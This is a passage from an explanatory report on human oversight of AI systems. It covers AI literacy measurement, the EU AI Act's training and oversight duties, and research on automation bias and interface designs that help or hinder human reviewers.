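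Self-report scales are popular because thousands of people can complete them online in a few minutes. One common scale, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy" (SNAIL), has 31 items covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The weakness of these scales is that respondents need to know a good deal about AI to judge how much they know about it.

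Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how consistently people answer a scale's items and normally runs from 0 to 1. Hossain's six core items on AI literacy reached 0.775, which is respectable. But alpha doesn't show whether people rate themselves accurately, so it will also be high if those who overrate themselves on one item overrate themselves on the rest.

Tom can't pass a knowledge test on confidence alone. But he may know exactly why chatbots invent books and still pass on a chatbot's book list unchecked on a busy afternoon. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from a feeling or attitude, and notes that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. Neither Tom's trust in the chatbot nor his knowledge of it determines whether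 he will check the list.

The behavioural task is the closest to oversight, but it has problems too. Tom may check more carefully because he knows somebody is watching. Three invented books in ten is also far more than he would see at work with a good chatbot, so he will be more alert. Somebody also has to know the right answers, which is easy when the question is whether a book exists. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If the chatbot calls a real novel "suitable for a grieving child", Tom can't check that in the library's catalogue.

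Existing instruments are weak, even for questionnaires. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, who found that the validated scales were built for students and general populations. Researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity, and none across cultures. Interface therefore advises against certifying people's AI literacy until a validated measure exists, because a certificate could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses.

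AI literacy scales can also give low scores to people who use AI carefully. Hossain sorted his students by how they used chatbots for writing. The "strategic" group, about a third of them, used AI most deliberately and critically but had the lowest scores on every outcome scale. Hossain attributes this to the wording. Such scales mostly consist of statements like "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", and a student who keeps AI out of much of her work will agree with fewer of them. His outcome measures were self-reports, so he can't show that these students wrote better essays. Still, a scale for overseers could easily have the same problem. If it gives points for how much a person does with AI, a reviewer who rightly rejects half of what a bad system produces may score lower than a colleague who approves everything.

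### Do people who rate themselves as AI-literate judge themselves better?

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a much-cited experiment on whether people can tell how well they are doing when they work with AI. In it, 246 adults in the United States worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT-4o open on the same screen, and had to send it at least one message per problem. In one problem, they read an argument that a lie detector is worthless against someone who truly knows she is lying, and chose which of five conclusions its author implies. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, then estimated how many of the 20 they had got right, and finally filled in the AI literacy questionnaire SNAIL.

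In a second experiment, 245 people solved the same problems with ChatGPT and 207 without it. The researchers promised extra money to those whose estimates came close to their actual scores, in case people in the first experiment hadn't put any thought into their estimates.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
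| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT alone, average of 100 runs | 13.7 | | |

People using ChatGPT solved three to four more problems than those without it. But on average they did slightly worse than ChatGPT did alone, so their checking did not improve on its answers overall. In the first experiment nobody scored above 16, so the average participant believed she had done better than anyone actually did. Participants also overrated ChatGPT. Before the task they guessed that it would solve about 16.5 of the problems on its own, and after working with it they raised this to 17.7.

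Trust in ChatGPT probably helps explain why they missed its mistakes. Of the 246 people in the first experiment, 145 described a high level of trust in it, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from the lead author's institution, adds that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

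The researchers also checked whether people were at least more confident when they were right. For each person they computed the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that, if one picks one of her right answers and one of her wrong answers at random, she was more confident in the right one. A person who is guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The average was 0.62 for people using ChatGPT, in both experiments, and 0.61 for those without it. It can be turned into the d′ of signal detection theory, if both bell curves have the same width:

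d′ = √2 × Z(AUC) = 1.41 × 0.31 ≈ 0.4

These participants were far worse at spotting their own errors than the reviewer in the earlier example was at spotting the AI's errors before her course, when her d′ was about 1.5.

The result that got the most attention was that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second). Their actual scores were no better (correlations of −0.06 and −0.04). In the second experiment, they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21 between technical understanding and AUC). Self-rated critical appraisal, which seems to be the skill an overseer needs most, had no clear link with actual scores in either experiment.

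These effects are small. A correlation of 0.2 means that self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in how far people overestimated themselves. The correlation could arise because some people rate themselves generously on everything, including AI literacy and logic problems. Since participants filled in SNAIL after the problems, those who thought they had done well may also have felt more expert. Fernandes and colleagues warn that people with limited knowledge may overrate their AI literacy, and that a high self-rating may not mean that someone uses AI well.

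The study is better evidence against self-report scales than against AI literacy. An employer who picked overseers by their SNAIL scores would not have got people who solved more of these problems with ChatGPT or judged their own performance more accurately. Finding out whether people who actually know more about AI are overconfident would take a knowledge test. The participants also received no teaching, so the study doesn't show that a course on AI makes people worse at judging themselves.

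The study also doesn't establish that ChatGPT made people overconfident. The researchers compared their first experiment with an earlier study of 3,543 people who solved the same problems without help, and estimated that this bias was about twice as large with AI. But when they recruited a group without AI for the second experiment, that group overestimated itself as much as the group with AI did.

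Overestimation isn't universal either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted scores on a six-question final test that were too low by an average of between half a question and one question, whether or not they had used AI beforehand. LSAT problems, which have plausible wrong answers, may be especially likely to make people overestimate themselves. A French school study found that self-reports also failed to predict how pupils behaved.

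### The PISA test in 2029

A better measure may come from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, which many governments use to compare their school systems. The 2029 round will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time, according to *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026), an announcement from the German learning platform AI Campus. The test's design draws on the AILit framework. The announcements of the framework give no date for the results, but countries will have no comparable PISA figures on AI literacy before 2029.

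How much the results reveal about oversight will depend on the tasks. The restaurant exercise would be a good task if it mixed sound recommendations with invented ones and the OECD also counted the sound ones that pupils rejected. Reporting AI literacy separately from media literacy would also help, because a pupil may be good at recognising a slanted newspaper article and still accept whatever a chatbot tells her about photosynthesis.

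PISA tests 15-year-olds, so it won't assess people who oversee AI at work. A recruiter who is forty today finished school long before AI literacy was taught there. Her employer will have to test her with bad shortlists to find out whether she can catch them.

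## The legal approach: organisations must train the people who use and oversee AI

Lawmakers acted before a good test of AI literacy existed, because banks, hospitals and employers were already using AI to make decisions about people. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation assigns oversight to particular people and must prepare them for the work. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems and what an overseer must be able to do with them. Article 26 covers the people an organisation puts in charge of oversight, and Article 4 covers everyone who works with AI of any kind.

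The Act distinguishes between the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it professionally. If a bank buys credit-scoring software from another company and Ana, a credit officer, reviews its recommendations, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses.

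### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the software company has to make possible for Ana. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text.

- Ana must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the software company used mostly salaried employees' records to build the system, she should know that scores for freelancers are less reliable. She should also notice if refusals of freelancers suddenly double.
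- She must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- She must be able to interpret the output correctly. A 12% risk of default means that about 88 in 100 similar applicants would repay, so it doesn't show that this applicant won't.
- She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to override its output. For example, she might approve a loan for someone whose income fell last year only because he was on parental leave.
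- She must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For credit software, that might mean that applications wait for an officer. If the software refused everyone while it was switched off, stopping it would make things worse.

These abilities cover most of the overseer's loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, from noticing an anomaly to intervening. Article 26 deals with the reporting of failures.

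Article 14 is a legal requirement on the system, which has to reach the bank in a form that enables overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The software company can explain automation bias in the manual and put a warning on the screen, but it can't know whether Ana is thinking about it late on a Friday afternoon. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* identifies this as an enforcement problem, because a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was aware of. It also criticises the law for concentrating on providers, although design and context cause the bias too.

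The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum work from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

### What employers owe their overseers

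Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because it lists competence and training separately, a bank that sends an employee on a course has not met the requirement if the employee still can't oversee the AI.

To have authority, she must at least be able to approve a loan against the software's recommendation. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission takes a similar position in its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who can't overturn its output.

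The article does not define support, but it could reasonably include enough time for each file and someone to call when the software behaves oddly. An employer can provide authority and support, which are roughly the conditions for effective oversight that a course can do least about.

Article 26 does not specify how many hours of training Ana needs or how many files she may review in a day. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. So the bank decides what is "necessary", though an authority or a court may later disagree.

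Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that they are subject to its use. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Some companies assume that the supplier handles all this. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who prepares deployers for the law lists "That is the vendor's job" among the misconceptions they hold.

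### How the duty to train all staff became softer

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever the risk. It covers their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on their behalf, such as contractors. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, a company whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT has to tell them about specific risks, including that the chatbot may invent facts. Employers should consider whether even staff with a degree in AI know the organisation's own systems and the legal and ethical risks.

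The original Article 4, which took effect on 2 February 2025, obliged organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy, as quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025). Interface points out that neither the Act nor the Commission defined "sufficient". The Commission said in its answers that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain certificates, and that an internal record of training was enough. But it warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

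In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the direct duty on organisations and leave it to governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament defended the duty, and the negotiators kept it in a softer form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and the member states have to help them, and the Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

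The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for the change. Stakeholders reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it burdened smaller companies in particular. The preamble gives no figures. It adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". But the old duty added little beyond paperwork for companies that would train their staff anyway, and a softer duty will probably mean less training at the others. The argument from burden is therefore strongest for companies that already trained their staff well and spent time documenting it.

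The change may affect everyday inspections less than the new wording suggests, because the Commission had never asked employers to measure anyone's literacy. It matters more in a dispute. Under the old wording, a regulator could argue that a bank whose staff had watched one ten-minute video had not ensured a sufficient level of literacy. The bank can now reply that the video supported the development of literacy. That argument may fail, because the new Article 4 still requires measures that take account of people's knowledge, the context of use and the people affected.

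The Commission does not seem to have published the new examples by autumn 2026. It already had a collection of more than 40 training initiatives from companies and public bodies, but it warns that copying them does not create a presumption of compliance. *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, a Spanish news article published by OKdiario after the amendment, still describes internal records as acceptable and certificates as unnecessary. National authorities have been able to supervise Article 4 since August 2026.

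The preamble also suggests that governments and the Commission could draw on DigComp and the AILit Framework. Given what AILit leaves out, the two frameworks would suit the employees who write advertisements better than they would suit Ana.

### What each article requires at the bank

The table shows how the duties would divide between Ana's bank and its software supplier.

| Provision | Who must act | What this means for the credit software | Applies from |
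|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Supplier and bank | Each supports the AI literacy of its staff and contractors who work with AI, including those who never see a loan application | 2 February 2025, in softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Supplier | It designs the software so that Ana can understand, monitor, override and stop it, and identifies oversight measures for the bank to carry out | 2 December 2027 |
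| Article 26(2) | Bank | It chooses Ana, makes sure she is competent and trained, and gives her authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | Bank | It monitors the software, suspends it if it appears to present a risk, and informs the supplier and the authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Bank | It tells applicants that it uses the software in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |

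Banks fulfil the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This exception does not extend to Article 26(2), so banks still need a competent overseer.

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. For these products, the Commission may limit requirements, including Article 14, where the safety rules give equal or better protection. The radiologist's bleeding detector could fall into this group.

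Of the three articles, only the softened Article 4 covers Ana until December 2027. Her bank has to support her AI literacy, as it does for the marketing staff, but the AI Act does not yet require it to make her a competent overseer.

### The case for making organisations responsible

A legal duty makes clear who is responsible for a failure. If the bank wrongly refuses hundreds of freelancers, an investigator can ask whom it assigned to oversee the software, what training they had, and whether they could overrule it. If oversight were only a general capacity that schools should build, nobody in particular would be responsible. Organisations also control working conditions, which teachers don't. The bank can give Ana fewer files, better information and the authority to overrule the software.

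Employers can also fit the training to the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone overseeing credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. A general course would have to cover both and might teach neither well. The bank can use files from its own archive to teach Ana how this particular software treats freelancers. It can also train her when she needs the skill, whereas a school would have to prepare her decades earlier, before the software existed.

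Langer and colleagues name Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms than the AI Act. The Act lists what the person involved must be able to do. If a law merely requires a person to take part, a company can comply by having someone click "approve".

Its duties cover only professional use, so nobody had to train Maria, the bus driver, before she asked a chatbot about her tablets. Governments have started to address people like her in other ways. In November, national ministers approved conclusions on the need for citizens at all stages of life to engage critically and responsibly with AI (Council of the EU, *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI*, 2026). These conclusions are political commitments and give Maria no right to a course.

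### Certificates are easier to inspect than competence

The main objection to this approach is that an inspector can check whether training took place far more easily than whether it worked. The bank can produce a list of names, dates and course titles in a minute. To find out whether Ana can spot a wrong refusal, the inspector would have to test her on files whose correct answers he already knows. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that regulators can observe procedure, such as who was assigned and how they were trained, but that procedure is a poor guide to capability.

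This gives a bank a reason to spend on training that produces records. A forty-minute online course with a quiz is cheap, and the software logs who finished it. A day spent reviewing old files with an experienced colleague might teach Ana more, but it leaves less evidence and takes two people away from their work. The bank may therefore choose the online course even if both it and the inspector act in good faith.

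Defenders of the law can reply that authorities look harder after something has gone wrong. The Commission says in its answers on Article 4 that penalties may be more likely if there is proof that an incident resulted from a lack of training or guidance. Enforcement after an incident works best for harms that people notice, such as a robot injuring a worker. A freelancer who is refused a loan usually assumes that the bank had good reasons, and she cannot see the other freelancers it refused, so there may never be an incident to investigate.

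### How authorities could test whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking compliance. One is for an auditor to work through a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has learnt about her tendency to trust AI too much, whether her training was adequate, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an auditor could confirm that a company had taken every step without finding out whether any of them helped. It is also hard to know when a list is complete, since it could go on to specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift.

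The alternative is an empirical test in which overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode decisions correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the software's recommendations, to see which helped overseers most.

Such tests require experience in psychology or in studying how people use computers, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after each software update or change of staff.

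Testing individuals takes a lot of time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the bank wants to know whether Ana catches 80% of the software's wrong recommendations or only 60%. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval), which includes both figures. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. But if 5% of the files contain errors, as they might in real work, she has to review 2,000 files to encounter 100 errors. At five minutes a file, that takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

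The bank could plant more errors per file, but that would make Ana more alert than usual. It could also divide the 2,000 files among ten officers, who would need about 17 hours each. The bank would then know fairly well how many errors the team catches, but with only ten errors per officer it would learn little about Ana. Article 26(2) concerns the competence of the people assigned, so a good team result would not quite prove compliance.

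Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible, but a company can avoid the test by filling in its checklist neatly enough. An authority could guard against this by also testing a few companies at random.

Neither method solves the lack of concrete standards. Langer and colleagues warn that without them, a company could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible, while small businesses might avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply. Standards bodies are working on criteria, though no lending system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

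Bauer proposes that companies use contracts to show that their overseers are competent. Suppose the bank pays another firm to have skilled people check AI-written credit assessments, and the firm promises compensation if it misses an error. A firm with incompetent checkers would have to pay often, so a large promise is a sign of competence. The promise has to exceed the loss, because the bank can't always prove that the checkers failed. If an error costs the bank €100,000 and it can prove the failure half the time, the compensation has to be at least:

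€100,000 ÷ 0.5 = €200,000

In Bauer's model, proof becomes harder when the checkers rely on the same underlying AI model as the system they check, since both may then make the same mistakes. Courts may also refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. English courts allow it if the payment protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as such an interest. He also chose the model's values to fit legal sources and earlier work, rather than estimating them from data on real contracts. Even if the idea worked, it would protect the bank against bad loans, but a freelancer whom the software wrongly refused could claim nothing under the contract because they would not be a party to it.

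## The case that design and working conditions matter more than training

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on people who worked with automated aids, many of them in aviation. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This casts doubt on the assumption behind checklists, tests and contracts that an employer who chooses and trains people well will get good oversight from them. If they are right, an employer should spend less on courses and more on fixing whatever draws an overseer's attention away, such as heavy caseloads and screens on which agreeing takes one click and objecting takes ten.

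### Why attention drifts away from a machine that usually works

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simplified simulator, following a target while watching gauges and responding to events. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do, usually correctly. The gauges were always accurate.

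Students who had both the aid and the gauges did worse than students who had only the gauges whenever the aid failed. When the aid didn't announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, and some later remembered warning signs that had never appeared. Skitka's group also found that two-person crews did no better than people flying alone.

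Parasuraman and Manzey explain these results by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch all of them closely, so she gives less attention to any that seem to run without her, such as an automated one. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when watching the system was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently.

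Attention can fail even when a person looks in the right place. She may glance at a gauge that contradicts the computer and not take in what it means. If nothing bad follows, she develops learned carelessness, which lasts until she notices a failure and becomes vigilant again for a while.

This mechanism explains why a course might do little. A course changes what people know, but a person can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. She also keeps learning the opposite lesson at work. Suppose she spends a day practising on wrong outputs, then goes back to checking 100 outputs a day from a system that is right 199 times in 200. In a year of 220 working days she handles 22,000 outputs, of which about 110 are wrong. Nobody tells her about the ones she misses, and nearly every check she makes seems to have been unnecessary.

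The claim that the bias "cannot be prevented" is still stronger than the evidence. Even Skitka's group, in the study of crews, found that training about the bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. The bias also varies a good deal between people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the general public changed an answer to follow incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets may have differed from the public in many ways besides their training.

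*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found a much weaker bias or none. An overseer who cares about the result may therefore be less vulnerable than a student in a simulator, but she has to stay careful for years, whereas an experiment lasts an hour or two.

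### Green's case against using people as a safeguard

Ben Green, a policy researcher at the University of Michigan, applied such findings to government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some forbid only fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" involvement, which means that an official must understand the system and have real authority over it. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people can't reliably do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning have not solved the problem.

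Suppose a city council buys a program that flags benefit claims as probable fraud, and Leila, a caseworker, reviews 60 flags a day. She confirms nearly all of them. The council can now tell claimants, journalists and judges that a person decides every case. People may accept a program they would have rejected if it had run alone, even though Leila hardly changes the outcomes. This is what Green means when he says oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms.

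When the program wrongly flags a family, the council and the software company can blame Leila for not catching the mistake, even though she had the least control over what went wrong. She didn't choose the program or the data, or set her workload of 60 flags a day.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision must justify doing so and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Then the public reviews this justification through a democratic process and approves or rejects it before the agency adopts the algorithm. Under this proposal, the council would have to test whether caseworkers like Leila catch false accusations at 60 flags a day. If they don't, it would have to change the job or give up the program.

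Green's proposal would require deployers to show that human oversight works before they use a system. The EU AI Act tells a deployer to assign a competent overseer, but allows the system to be used without evidence that the overseer catches errors. Training could still qualify under Green's proposal, because a council that showed its trained caseworkers caught the errors would pass the first stage.

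A slow review under Green's scheme could delay a program that would have made fewer mistakes than caseworkers, who also accuse families wrongly without any software. The scheme also still requires competence, both in Leila and in the people who examine the council's plans, because they must judge whether its evidence is any good. Green writes about governments, so his scheme would not cover a private bank's credit software.

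Some psychologists also doubt human overseers because people can make an AI's decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes studies of baggage screening, face matching and medical diagnosis in which people with an AI's help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The article's explanation is that people feel a need to contribute and underestimate the system. If so, warning overseers about automation bias could lead them to overrule the system even more often when it is right. However, these studies measure accuracy, not whether anyone noticed unfair treatment.

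### When it takes effort to disagree

Small features of an overseer's screen can change what she accepts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers counted only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

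The researchers varied one screen feature that is common in real workplaces. Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right value for any figure they marked incorrect, and this group corrected the AI less often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites this result as evidence that automation bias comes partly from people's preference for mental shortcuts.

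People who had to type accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Overall, they were right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others, and this small advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's characteristics. The text box seems mainly to have made people require more evidence before they called a figure wrong, which signal detection theory describes as a shift in the response criterion.

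The result still matters where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. If Ana, the credit officer, can approve the software's refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it, the form pushes her towards refusing loans. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers behave this way, but they tested only online workers. They suggest having one group judge whether an output is wrong and another work out the right answer. Ana's bank could also require a paragraph for both choices.

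The other two changes the researchers tried made no clear difference. Some participants saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three right ones, but both groups treated the later figures alike. Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% did not help either, perhaps because the bonus was small or because people were already doing their best. The strongest predictor of performance was participants' existing attitude to AI. Among those who had answered a survey a week earlier, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This is evidence against the view that conditions explain everything, although it may be a better argument for selecting overseers carefully than for training them.

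Employers also control how much time people have for their work, but the effect of time pressure on automation bias is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others. A hurried person may accept the advice without reading it, or ignore it because she has no time to look at it.

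Whether or not lack of time affects the bias, it makes thorough checking impossible. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on areas where they thought the AI was weak. Faas and colleagues recommend interfaces that make the overseer's role clear, show how the AI reached its grades, let overseers contribute something of value and put them in touch with one another. They base these recommendations on workshop discussions and psychological research into what makes jobs satisfying, so whether such interfaces help people catch more errors remains to be tested.

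### Showing doctors when to be suspicious

A screen can also show an overseer where to look. In an earlier trial, described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors, even after 20 hours of AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about the advice's accuracy would help. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious clinical errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

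Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues, which are described in the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a website that republishes registry records.

1. At the top of the panel, the doctor saw how accurately ChatGPT had diagnosed cases in standard medical datasets. This was meant to remind her that it makes mistakes, before she read its advice.
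2. Beside the recommendation, she saw a coloured signal. Three AI models from different companies had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of their ratings set the colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three were completely confident.

For example, if ChatGPT usually got 80% of such cases right and the three models gave ratings of 60%, 70% and 80%, the average would be 70% and the doctor would see a red cue. The planned sessions lasted about 75 minutes. Reviewers who did not know which doctors had seen the cues scored the answers, giving points for listing plausible diagnoses, weighing the findings for and against them, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps.

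Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the real benefit could be slight or large. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the signal. The score also combines flawed and sound cases, so it alone doesn't measure how many errors the doctors caught.

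The cues might help less on a ward, where errors are rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the signal turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 35 of every 40 red signals will mark a real error. But if 50 of 1,000 are wrong, the signal will turn red for 35 of them and for 95 of the 950 sound ones. About three in four red signals would then be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them. Models can also share mistakes. The errors in the trial came from people, and the three models may have recognised those more easily than errors they would make themselves. If the models shared a mistake, a green signal would falsely reassure the doctor.

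The format of the AI's reasoning also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which radiologists did best when the model explained its diagnosis step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well. A hospital would struggle to predict this without a test.

Another design is selective prediction, in which a system withholds its recommendation when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this design also increases false negatives, where someone overlooks a problem that is there. One possible reason is that people take the system's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

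### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation can also hide the AI's answer until the overseer has recorded her own. The radiologist would read the scan, enter "no bleeding", and only then learn that the program had flagged a possible bleed. She would have read the whole scan without knowing the program's answer, and their disagreement would give her a specific reason to look again.

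The timing of an AI's advice affects even experienced doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw the AI's explanation first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate versions of meals with an AI's help. Some got the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it, which the paper calls cognitive forcing. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most. An employer who lets staff choose their own interface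 may therefore get the least effective one.

Whether the design is worth using depends on what happens after the reviewer and the AI disagree. Suppose a reviewer has 200 yes-or-no cases, the AI is wrong on 10 of them, and she is right 85% of the time on her own. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with it on average on 8.5 of the 10 cases it got wrong and 28.5 of the 190 it got right. That gives her 37 cases to look at again, and the AI is right in about three quarters of them.

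| What she does with the 37 disagreements | Errors left in 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Always gives way to the AI | 10 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 30 |
| Looks again and settles 80% of them correctly | 8.9 |
| Looks again and settles 90% of them correctly | 5.2 |

The design shows her nearly all of the AI's errors, but if she settles only 80% of the disagreements correctly, she works through all 200 cases herself and does hardly better than the AI would alone. The figures would be worse if the cases that confuse her also confused the AI, because the two would then agree on more of its errors.

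### Good conditions still need someone who can use them

The other improvements also depend on what the overseer knows. Extra time is useful to Ana only if she knows what to look for in a file, and the authority to overrule the software is dangerous if she can't tell a bad refusal from a good one. A red signal prompts a doctor to think again, but she has to find the error herself. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants corrected 82% of the figures with a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so the people who missed these errors had the information but didn't understand it.

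One can therefore think of oversight as a series of steps, each of which can fail:

chance of preventing harm = chance of noticing × chance of judging correctly × chance of being able to act

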